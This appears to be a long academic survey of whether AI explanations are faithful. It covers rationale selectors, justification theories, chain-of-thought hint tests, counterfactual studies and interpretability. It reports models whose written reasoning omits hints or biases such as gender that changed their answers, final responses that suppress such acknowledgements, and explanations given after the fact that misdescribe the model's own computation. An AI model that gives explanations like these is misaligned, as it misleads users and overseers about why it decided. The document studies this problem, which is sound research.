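The first rule applies, and the label is "positive". The selector then proposes "laughed from start to finish". Without "Iceland" in its input, the classifier falls back on the second rule and still outputs "positive", so the highlight passes. But if we change "laughed" to "yawned" in the full review, the label stays the same. The phrase supports the label when the classifier receives it alone, which is all that Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee, but it did not affect the classifier's decision on the full review.

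### The dispute over order

Zheng and colleagues agree that the problem starts with a selector nobody understands, but they want an unbiased selector to produce the rationale before the prediction. They object that text with hidden words is unlike the training data, and this objection also applies to the verification step.

Jacovi and Goldberg's implementation partly answers this objection. They use BERT, which learned language by filling in hidden words, and they include randomly highlighted texts when they train it on the task, so the classifier has already been trained on incomplete text. But a selector's choices differ from random ones, and the Iceland case shows that a classifier can respond sensibly to an excerpt and still reach its answer in a different way.

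If a model selects words before classifying, readers can conclude that its classifier received only those words. They can call the words a fair summary only if someone has established how the selector works, as Zheng and colleagues insist. If a model classifies first, readers can conclude that it gave this label to the full text and gives the same label to the selected words alone. They can't conclude that the other words made no difference, which was the original attraction of rationale models. Neither design is enough to justify the explanation "positive because the acting is superb."

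Which order is better depends partly on what the reader wants to know. Predict-select-verify can directly answer whether a model treats a passage as favourable. A reader who wants to know everything that influenced the decision needs the order that Zheng and colleagues prefer, along with an account of the selector that current models don't provide.

### Comparing rationales with human annotations

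Whether the highlighted words support the prediction is a separate question. Researchers often approach it by measuring how much those words overlap with the words that annotators marked as justifying the text's correct label. Suppose annotators mark "acting is superb" and "ending moved me" in our film review, and the model selects only the first phrase. Every word it selected was marked, but it found only half of the marked words, so its F1 score is 67 per cent.

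This score can't show faithfulness, because the annotators marked the review without reference to the model. An honest selector and a dominant selector that both highlight "disappointed" get the same score. The comparison also mixes the two readings. Annotators typically know what they think of a review when they mark it, so their marks are evidence for a decision. But a model that selects first is supposed to be producing a summary.

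A high score doesn't show that the rationale supports the prediction either. Annotators mark evidence for the correct label, which may not be the label the model predicted. If the model selected both phrases of praise and then answered "negative", it would score 100 per cent with words that contradict its answer. Annotators can also share a mistaken idea of what matters, or leave out grounds that they would rather not cite. And if an annotator stops after marking one good phrase, a model that selects only the next good phrase could score zero.

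Measuring agreement with annotators is still useful for finding some faults. If a model highlights full stops where people mark praise, something has probably gone wrong. But high agreement does not prove that the model is free of faults.

### The case against rewarding plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against training models to produce plausible highlights, even as a way to eliminate implausible-looking codes made of commas and full stops. People give explanations for many purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Plausibility helps with persuasion, which may be the explainer's goal, but the recipient wants to understand how the model reached its decision. She can then judge for herself whether the steps make sense.

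Rewarding plausibility is most harmful when the model is wrong, because it makes a selector more likely to choose "disappointed" when "Iran" determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to lying rather than an innocent mistake, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Miller is more sympathetic to persuasion. He suggests that if the aim is for people to trust a system, a convincing explanation could sometimes be better than a more likely one, provided it leads them to act in some positive way. His suggestion has some merit when the system is more accurate than its users. Suppose a model is right about 80 reviews in 100 and users accept 70 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If plausible highlights raise acceptance to 90 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, users accept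 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

Users now benefit from more right answers, but the highlights haven't helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. One in five of the answers they accept is wrong, as before. Telling users that the model is right 80 per cent of the time could encourage the same trust without implying anything false about individual decisions.

### Right answers on bad grounds

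The Iceland classifier also shows that an explanation can be true without supporting the prediction. Suppose that 95 per cent of the training reviews that mentioned Iceland were favourable because most of them came from a fan club, but that favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally likely to mention Iceland among those the classifier receives now.

The classifier's prediction is correct, since the reviewer laughed from start to finish, and an accurate display that highlights "Iceland" identifies what produced the prediction. But the word no longer has any bearing on whether people like a film, so the classifier got this review right by luck. The highlight gives the reader a reason not to count on the classifier next time.

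If the display instead highlights "laughed from start to finish", those words support the label about as well as any could. A reader who checks them will correctly conclude that the reviewer enjoyed the film, but she will also wrongly conclude that the classifier responded to the laughter. This rationale justifies the label better than the previous one but leaves her with a worse understanding of the classifier. She will expect it to label "Shot in Iceland, and I yawned from start to finish" as negative, but it will label the sentence as positive.

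### Justification without explanation

Some philosophers think that justification is what we should have been asking for all along. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Methods such as LIME and SHAP promise a system's motivating reasons, the reasons that moved it to its decision.
2. They can't deliver these, because they only approximate the system locally. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the story that fits one loan applicant may not fit the next.
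3. What people affected by a decision mainly need is a normative reason, which shows that the decision was right or at least acceptable.
4. We can assess normative reasons without knowing how the system works.
5. A system that is reliable and justifiable can therefore deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

Their main model for assessing decisions is an appeals court, where a judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, without trying to find out what moved the trial judge. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly holds that an institution's justifying reasons matter in law, not its officials' motives. It adds that opaque AI could plausibly meet this standard if we judged its explanations in something like a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. But passing as human is close to being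 plausible, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies unless the test's judges also check that the reasons are legally sound.

Babic and colleagues apply their view to a queue for kidney transplants. An algorithm puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 Black patients in good health, nearly all in their twenties. A weighted formula fitted after the fact would not give Tom, a Black patient who is 57th, a moral reason for his place. A justification would have to consider his need, his chances of a successful transplant and the years he might gain, and respect principles such as keeping race out of the decision. It is hard to see what could justify the outcome in this extreme case. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning.

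The argument is convincing about what Tom is owed, but it separates justification from explanation too sharply. Asking whether race entered the decision means asking what caused the decision, even if someone can find out by changing the recorded race and running the algorithm again. Babic and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception in their legal example, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter on appeal.

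Another of their examples suggests that explanations matter. They imagine an allocation algorithm that is transparent, and fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it. But people rightly lose trust in this one because they understand it. If it were opaque, someone could offer a good medical justification for most of its decisions and never discover the rule about cars.

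A highlight could serve as part of a justification even if it failed as an explanation. "Laughed from start to finish" is a good reason to label the Iceland review "positive", whether or not the classifier used those words. But a justification has to address considerations on both sides. In our first film review, it would have to include a reason why the acting and the ending outweigh the slow start. A selector that picks only words in favour of the chosen label leaves out the considerations against it.

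### Whether high-risk uses need explanations

If a system is right often enough, its users may not need an explanation or a justification for each output. The philosopher Juan Durán defends a version of this view, which he calls computational reliabilism. He argues that we are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, and that we can establish reliability from outside the algorithm, for example through testing and its record of successful use. The view is appealing in medicine, where a less accurate system can miss more diagnoses.

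Two 2026 papers in *Minds and Machines* accept much of this but question what has to be reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the whole process that ends in a person's belief must be reliable. Suppose a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

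Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who trusts it in a contaminated laboratory could be in danger. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the stakes. Most users can't assess that rate themselves and need independent certifiers, who need to know the system's main design choices and expected problems. So even this defence of opaque systems requires some information about how they work.

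In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) supports this point with experiments. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

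The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people decide when to follow a system. Buijsman reports that feature-importance scores and examples of what would have changed the output have made little or no difference to how well people rely on AI. He replies that these probably weren't good explanations, because they also failed to help people predict what the system would do. This is reasonable, but it risks making his claim impossible to refute, since any explanation that fails to help could be dismissed in the same way. A few studies provide better support. In them, explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved performance.

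His other arguments don't depend on accuracy. Someone who accepts the facts behind a decision but disputes the reasoning can't challenge it without knowing what the reasoning was. People also need to know how decisions work to plan their lives, and being able to plan for themselves matters even if the outcomes would be the same. The European Union's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of decisions made by high-risk systems, but *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that such rights are misleadingly reassuring because legal and machine reasoning are too different.

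Buijsman argues that in high-risk work we must be able to explain the decision, which we can do without explaining the system if the system has the right role. He therefore doesn't conclude that we should ban opaque systems from such work. At one insurance company, a system approves claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help, so a person can give reasons for every rejection. Another system suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results.

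This is better than asking a doctor to approve or overrule a verdict she can't check. But the sepsis system still influences the diagnosis by suggesting which evidence to collect. If it doesn't suggest the one test that would have revealed another illness, the doctor can explain her conclusion entirely from the results she has, and her explanation will not mention the missing test. She is then in much the same position as a classifier that receives "disappointed" without "Iran", except that she can ask for another test.

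## Written reasoning in language models

Suppose we ask a language model whether our film review is favourable. Before answering, it may write that the start was slow, that the reviewer praises the acting and was moved by the ending, and that the praise outweighs the complaint. This text is called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write one, often a page or more long, before answering, and readers are tempted to take it as the model's reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

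### Reasoning without a bottleneck

A language model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for its answer. Let x be the question, t the written reasoning and y the answer. The model M first draws t from a distribution that depends on x, then draws y from a distribution that depends on both:

t ~ M( · | x)

y ~ M( · | x, t)

This resembles a selector followed by a classifier, since the model first writes something people can read and then uses it to compute the answer. But the second line also includes x, so the language model still has the whole review when it answers, whereas the classifier in our rationale model received only "acting is superb" and ten blanks. If we keep the reasoning fixed and change the review's slow start to a dreadful one, the answer can change. A chain of thought can therefore fail the test that made the bottleneck argument attractive.

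The reasoning also isn't limited to words from the input. A chain of thought about a review can include praise for a plot twist that the reviewer never mentioned, whereas a highlight, even a misleading one, contains only words from the review.

Some researchers try to restore the bottleneck. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates the question into a program and then runs it to get the answer. The method suits only questions with a formal structure. It also has the same problem as the selector, because a model that has already computed an answer can write a program that just outputs it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) mentions work by Jia and colleagues, who intervene during training so that information reaches the answer through the text instead of directly from the question.

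### Before the answer and after it

In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide a reasoning model's output into an initial trace, an explanation for the user, and a final answer. The trace and the explanation can conflict. In one of their examples, the model writes in the trace that its result isn't among the options and attributes this to a typing error or a miscalculation, but the explanation presents one of the options as the one the information supports. Such conflicts became more common when Yang and colleagues had models skip or shorten the trace.

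Both of these texts precede the answer, so either could have influenced it. An explanation that a user requests afterwards comes too late to do so. It is a hypothesis about a finished computation, like a LIME explanation, even though the same network produced the answer and the explanation.

Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on stored patterns, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The model gave this description after answering, so the example shows that such explanations can be wrong but is weak evidence about text that a model writes before it answers. Barez and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence against chain of thought.

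### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's real reason and compare it with the text, so they plant one. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

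The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position and found that this pattern influenced models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

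Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and made each hint point to a wrong option. Five of the hints added text to the question, and with these the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

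| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted option | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

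The first figure probably understates how often models acknowledge the hint. A model can switch options by accident, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only moved the target option to the top of the list, and models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also accidents, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases.

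The rates also depend on the judge. When Young used keyword searches and a panel of three other models instead, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with the first judge, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The figures are therefore better for comparing hints within one study than for estimating how often a model gives its real reason.

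A rougher keyword count found words related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final responses to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Final responses may also omit the hint because they are brief and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the final response will usually not learn about the hint.

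### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and a text has to pick out a few of them. Barez and colleagues describe the computation in much the same way, but they require faithful reasoning to disclose all the relevant causes, so the disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means.

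If reasoning omits a hint only because it has to be selective, some of the model's other attempts should mention it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled many attempts for each question. With 16 attempts, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once, while two other small models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. A user normally gets only one attempt, and a high chance over 16 attempts can come from a low chance on each. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent.

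Their other argument is better. It divides the effect of a hint into a part that goes straight from the question to the answer and a part that goes through the reasoning. Let x′ be the question with the hint, t′ the reasoning the model writes for it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(x′, t) − p(x, t)

indirect effect = p(x, t′) − p(x, t)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 per cent when the model receives the question without the hint and the reasoning it originally wrote for that version. If we add the hint but keep that reasoning, the probability rises to 40 per cent, so the hint's direct effect is 30 percentage points. If we instead leave out the hint but supply the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, the probability is 35 per cent, so the indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

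Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had a clear indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was larger with the black squares.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. But the hint now has the role that "Iran" had for the dominant selector. It shapes the reasoning without being mentioned there, and the answer responds to that reasoning. A reader who checks every step learns something true about the last stage, but not why the model argued for this option. If she asked why it chose B, the explanation omits the main part of the answer, whatever we call this fault.

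### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The experimenter lets the model reason and answer, then edits the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The model is given the edited reasoning with the original question and answers again. If the answer changes, something about the original reasoning was a cause of the first answer. They found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied widely between tasks.

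Zaman and Srivastava applied an extreme version to reasoning that had already failed the hint test, replacing all of it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, with highs of 60 per cent for one small model and 72 per cent across two larger ones. The same reasoning can therefore fail one test of faithfulness and pass another.

Replacing the reasoning with three dots removes computation as well as content, because each token the model writes gives it another round of computation. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved some problems better after producing meaningless filler, particularly after training designed for it. A changed answer could therefore reflect lost computation rather than lost reasons. Rewording the text is a useful check because it keeps the meaning and most of the length. If the answer stays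 the same, it probably didn't depend on information hidden in the choice of words.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They conclude that the model wasn't relying on the step. But they also report that when researchers block one route to an answer inside a network, another often takes over. The model may have used the step when it was present and reached the answer by another route after it was deleted, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

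The most informative edit to a model's written reasoning changes which answer follows from it. Millière and Buckner contrast two philosophical accounts of inference. On Paul Boghossian's account, a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion, which is hard to establish for a language model. Nicholas Shea distinguishes associations between particular contents from procedures that work the same way whatever the content, and this distinction is easier to test.

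Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. It correctly writes that the third side is 13 cm, and we change this to 16. If the model adds up the sides in its written working, it should now answer 33. If it answers 30, it has ignored the altered step or corrected it silently. If it answers 57, the edit had an effect, but the model didn't infer the answer from the text. Only a consistent pattern of answers like 33, across many numbers and topics, would show that the model draws its conclusions from what it has written. Silent correction also happens without an edit. Barez and colleagues describe models that write a wrong intermediate result and then continue with the right one, without comment.

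### Changing what the question describes

A model's explanation can omit the influence of ordinary features of a question as well as that of artificially planted hints. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. The model preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials and cited age, skills and character. When they swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

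Their general method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question so that one concept changes or disappears and the rest stays the same.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times, writing its reasoning first.
4. The concept's effect is the average divergence between the answers before and after the change.
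5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always replied that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. Yet changing those actions had an effect of only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for changing the men's wealth. When the question didn't mention wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. Its noncommittal answer therefore depended partly on the mention of wealth. Matton and colleagues plausibly attribute this to safety training.

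On 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These samples are too small to rank the models. The 90 per cent interval for the highest score runs from 0.42 to 1.

The method can show that an explanation leaves out something influential. It is less reliable for showing that an explanation cites something irrelevant, because it changes one concept at a time. If either of two concepts is enough for the answer, as with the praise for the acting and the praise for the ending, changing only one leaves the answer the same. Both then seem irrelevant, and an accurate explanation that cites them gets a lower score.

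Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, change up to two features at once and ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the result. They took most of their cases from real records, for instance of patients with suspected heart disease. A second model sees the first model's answer for one patient and predicts its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

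gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right for 70 patients in 100 without explanations and 80 with them, errors fall from 30 to 20, a gain of 10/30, or 33 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. The gains persisted when the predictor received reasoning traces instead of explanations for the user.

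Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the larger models, and up to 15 per cent for the smallest, every predictor that read the explanation got the answer wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

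An explanation can also help prediction simply by being sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes, so most of the benefit did not require access to the first model's workings. Models' own explanations had a small advantage in all five families.

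An explanation that looks more human does not necessarily do better on such tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain their labels for film reviews and other texts by editing a text so that its label would change. When the study prompted models to pick out the evidence words first, their edits were smaller and closer to human ones but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

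### When the answer may need the text

Most of these tests use questions that a model might answer without writing anything, but hard problems could be different. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before producing the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, writing down intermediate results lets the model use them later. The written steps would then be part of the computation rather than a report on it, as they are when someone multiplies two long numbers on paper.

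This is the best argument for treating a chain of thought as part of the decision. It applies to the steps the model needed, which an experimenter can look for by altering steps in the text. It doesn't show that the rest of the text was part of the decision, or explain why the model took this approach rather than another. In our film review, one short sentence states that the praise outweighs the slow start, and the text may not show how the model reached that judgement.

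In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They collected nearly 32,000 short rationales, each followed by a move. The rationales covered how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised games would have been little help in these conditions, and conclude that the reasoning was integral to the decisions. But ruling out memory doesn't show that the written text caused the moves, since the network could have assessed the opponent without it. A more direct test would be to replace a rationale for defecting with one for cooperating and check whether the model then cooperates.

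Evidence from poker seems to point the other way. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models stated their reasons before each action. Their explanations were mostly faithful in the simple opening round and more often rationalised later, when decisions were more complex. However, Wang and colleagues checked whether the stated reasons fitted the action and figures such as the odds of winning, and counted implausible justifications as rationalised. A bad player who sincerely overrates her hand and bets on it would fail this check, although she has given her real reason.

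### Asking for a reason can change the decision

If the reasoning a model writes before its answer influences that answer, asking for reasons can change it. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence justification, or with a brief mathematical one. The type of request affected every model's choices, but it affected conversational models much more than reasoning models. Surprisingly, models generally came closest to maximising their expected winnings when they gave the one-sentence justification, not the mathematical one.

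Asking for an explanation may change a reasoning model's answers less than a conversational model's, because a reasoning model already reasons before answering. A conversational model's explanation belongs to the decision it made when asked to explain. Suppose a company has such a model label reviews without giving reasons, and asks for reasons only when a customer complains. The new run may reach a different label, and even if it reaches the same one, its reasoning was not part of the original run.

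### The comparison with human confabulation

People also give reasons that didn't determine what they did. Wang and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that a coherent explanation may have little to do with what determined someone's behaviour. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation cite whatever would plausibly influence someone, as an onlooker would, rather than observing what influenced them.

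The parallel is closest for explanations that come after the answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, which is how anyone would guess the sum was done. Turpin and colleagues' finding also closely resembles the stockings finding, since in both cases position influenced a choice and no explanation mentioned it.

The comparison with shoppers fits less well when a model reasons before it answers. The shoppers had already chosen when they gave their reasons, whereas a chain of thought can help produce the answer even if it omits what started the reasoning. A better human comparison might be someone who talks herself into a choice. Ge and colleagues cite studies in which putting reasons into words changed people's preferences.

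Mayne and colleagues' substitution experiment bears on Nisbett and Wilson's claim about onlookers. A model's explanations predict its behaviour slightly better than another model's explanations do, which would not be expected if models only guessed at their own reasons as an outsider would. But this needn't mean that a model can observe its own workings. The same training shaped its decisions and its ideas about what matters, and that alone could make its guesses about itself better than an outsider's.

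We also have far better ways to check a model than a person. Nobody could make the same shopper choose a hundred times, with the stockings rearranged and no memory of earlier choices. Matton and colleagues had that kind of control with the nursing applicants, and they found the influence that every explanation had left out just by swapping the applicants' genders.

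## Explaining the selection from inside the network

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if we understand how the selector chose it. They knew of no standard method for interpreting a network like the selector, so they studied only its behaviour in their experiments. Other researchers, working mostly on language models, try to explain networks by examining their internal workings.

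### Where the explaining can stop

One objection is that the demand for explanation never ends. Suppose we build a second selector to mark the words that made the first one keep "disappointed", and it marks "Iran". We then need to know why the second selector marked that word, so we build a third, and so on.

The regress ends at the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know essentially everything about a network at that level, but knowing this doesn't explain how the network solves its task. They also quote Dmitry's Koan, a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can stop at a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

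Explanations in other sciences normally leave some of their parts unexplained. If every part had to be explained first, no explanation could be completed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron firing, which one explanation treats as a simple activity and another explains by the opening and closing of ion channels. We can explain a reflex by the firing of neurons even if we know nothing about ion channels.

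Zheng and colleagues don't need such a strong principle. They object to an unexplained component that receives the whole review and is powerful enough to determine the answer. A part that only detects the word "not" could stay unexplained without much harm. But many simple parts can together determine the answer, so we also need to know how they are connected.

### Parts, activities and organisation

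A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour in question. In a neural network the parts may be single neurons, but researchers more often look for features, which are patterns in the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced a path in which a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". The trace gave them only a hypothesis, which they tested by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the original answer, the swap should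 have made no difference.

The features come from a substitute network trained to imitate the original model, so the explanation could be wrong where the imitation is poor. The test is partly independent of the substitute because the original model produced "Sacramento". The analysis is slow because every prompt takes a lot of human work.

For the Iran review, a mechanistic hypothesis might be that one part of the selector responds to countries, a second adds up evidence for "negative", and a third makes the selector more likely to keep complaints when the second is active. We could test this by suppressing the second part. If "Iran" then stopped affecting which words the selector keeps, that would support the hypothesis. The idea for such a test would probably come from observing behaviour, such as the label changing when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". Williams and colleagues argue that the field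 undervalues behavioural evidence, and that odd cases and patterns of breakdown can show which mechanisms are worth looking for.

### The same answers by different steps

Suppose a film site flags reviews that praise either the acting or the ending, but not both. One program checks whether a review praises at least one and whether it praises both, and flags it if only the first check succeeds. Another program checks whether the review praises only the acting and whether it praises only the ending, and flags it if either check succeeds.

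| Acting praised | Ending praised | Program 1: at least one | Program 1: both | Program 2: acting alone | Program 2: ending alone | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs always agree, so a description of program 2 predicts everything program 1 does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps to match. Let sᵢ be the values that an explanation gives for layer i of a model, and xᵢ the model's actual activations there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that

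sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Our film review praises both the acting and the ending, so neither program flags it. In program 1, the "both" check prevents the flag, so forcing that check to zero makes the program flag the review. In program 2, neither check succeeds, so forcing either one to zero changes nothing.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept the distinction but doubt that layers are the right units, because the same computation can often be spread over more or fewer layers, and some mechanisms span several. They ask instead for explanations of parts that combine into an explanation of the whole. Each must be detailed enough for someone to reproduce what its part does, within a chosen margin of error. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true but not detailed enough. Among the explanations that meet this requirement,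 they prefer the least complex.

Their account also lets researchers restructure a model into simpler parts, as long as its input-output behaviour stays the same. This may make the model much easier to understand, but it seems to permit rewriting program 1 as program 2. The result would explain a system that gives the same answers as the original, and researchers would still have to show that the original takes the same steps.

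### What the label "negative sentiment" claims

Suppose a feature in the selector is strong for unfavourable reviews and weak for favourable ones. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal pattern) from its content (what the pattern represents). Labelling the feature "negative sentiment" is a claim about its content. The correlation shows that the feature carries information about sentiment, but that isn't enough to show that it represents sentiment. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to represent its age.

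Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information:** the pattern correlates with the property well enough that we could train a simple classifier to detect the property from it.
- **Use:** the model relies on this information, so its performance falls if we remove it.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong. If we copy it from an unfavourable review into the processing of a favourable one, the model becomes more likely to treat that review as unfavourable.

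A feature that meets these conditions is more than a mere correlation, but we may still not know what it represents. It could represent that the reviewer disliked the film, that the text contains a complaint, or that the selector has classified the review as negative. These usually occur together, so we need reviews in which they don't. "My brother called it dreadful, but I loved it" contains a complaint in a favourable review. "Interesting movie about the history of Iran" contains no complaint, but a biased selector may classify it as negative anyway. If the feature is strong for the Iran sentence and weak for the one about the brother, it probably represents the selector's classification. Labelling it "negative sentiment" would then wrongly suggest that a dominant selector was only collecting evidence.

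Common labelling methods can miss such differences. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then looks at the texts for which an entry is most active and names what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld explain that the usual check is whether the name predicts when the entry will be active. A name can pass this check even if it describes something that only correlates with the feature's real role.

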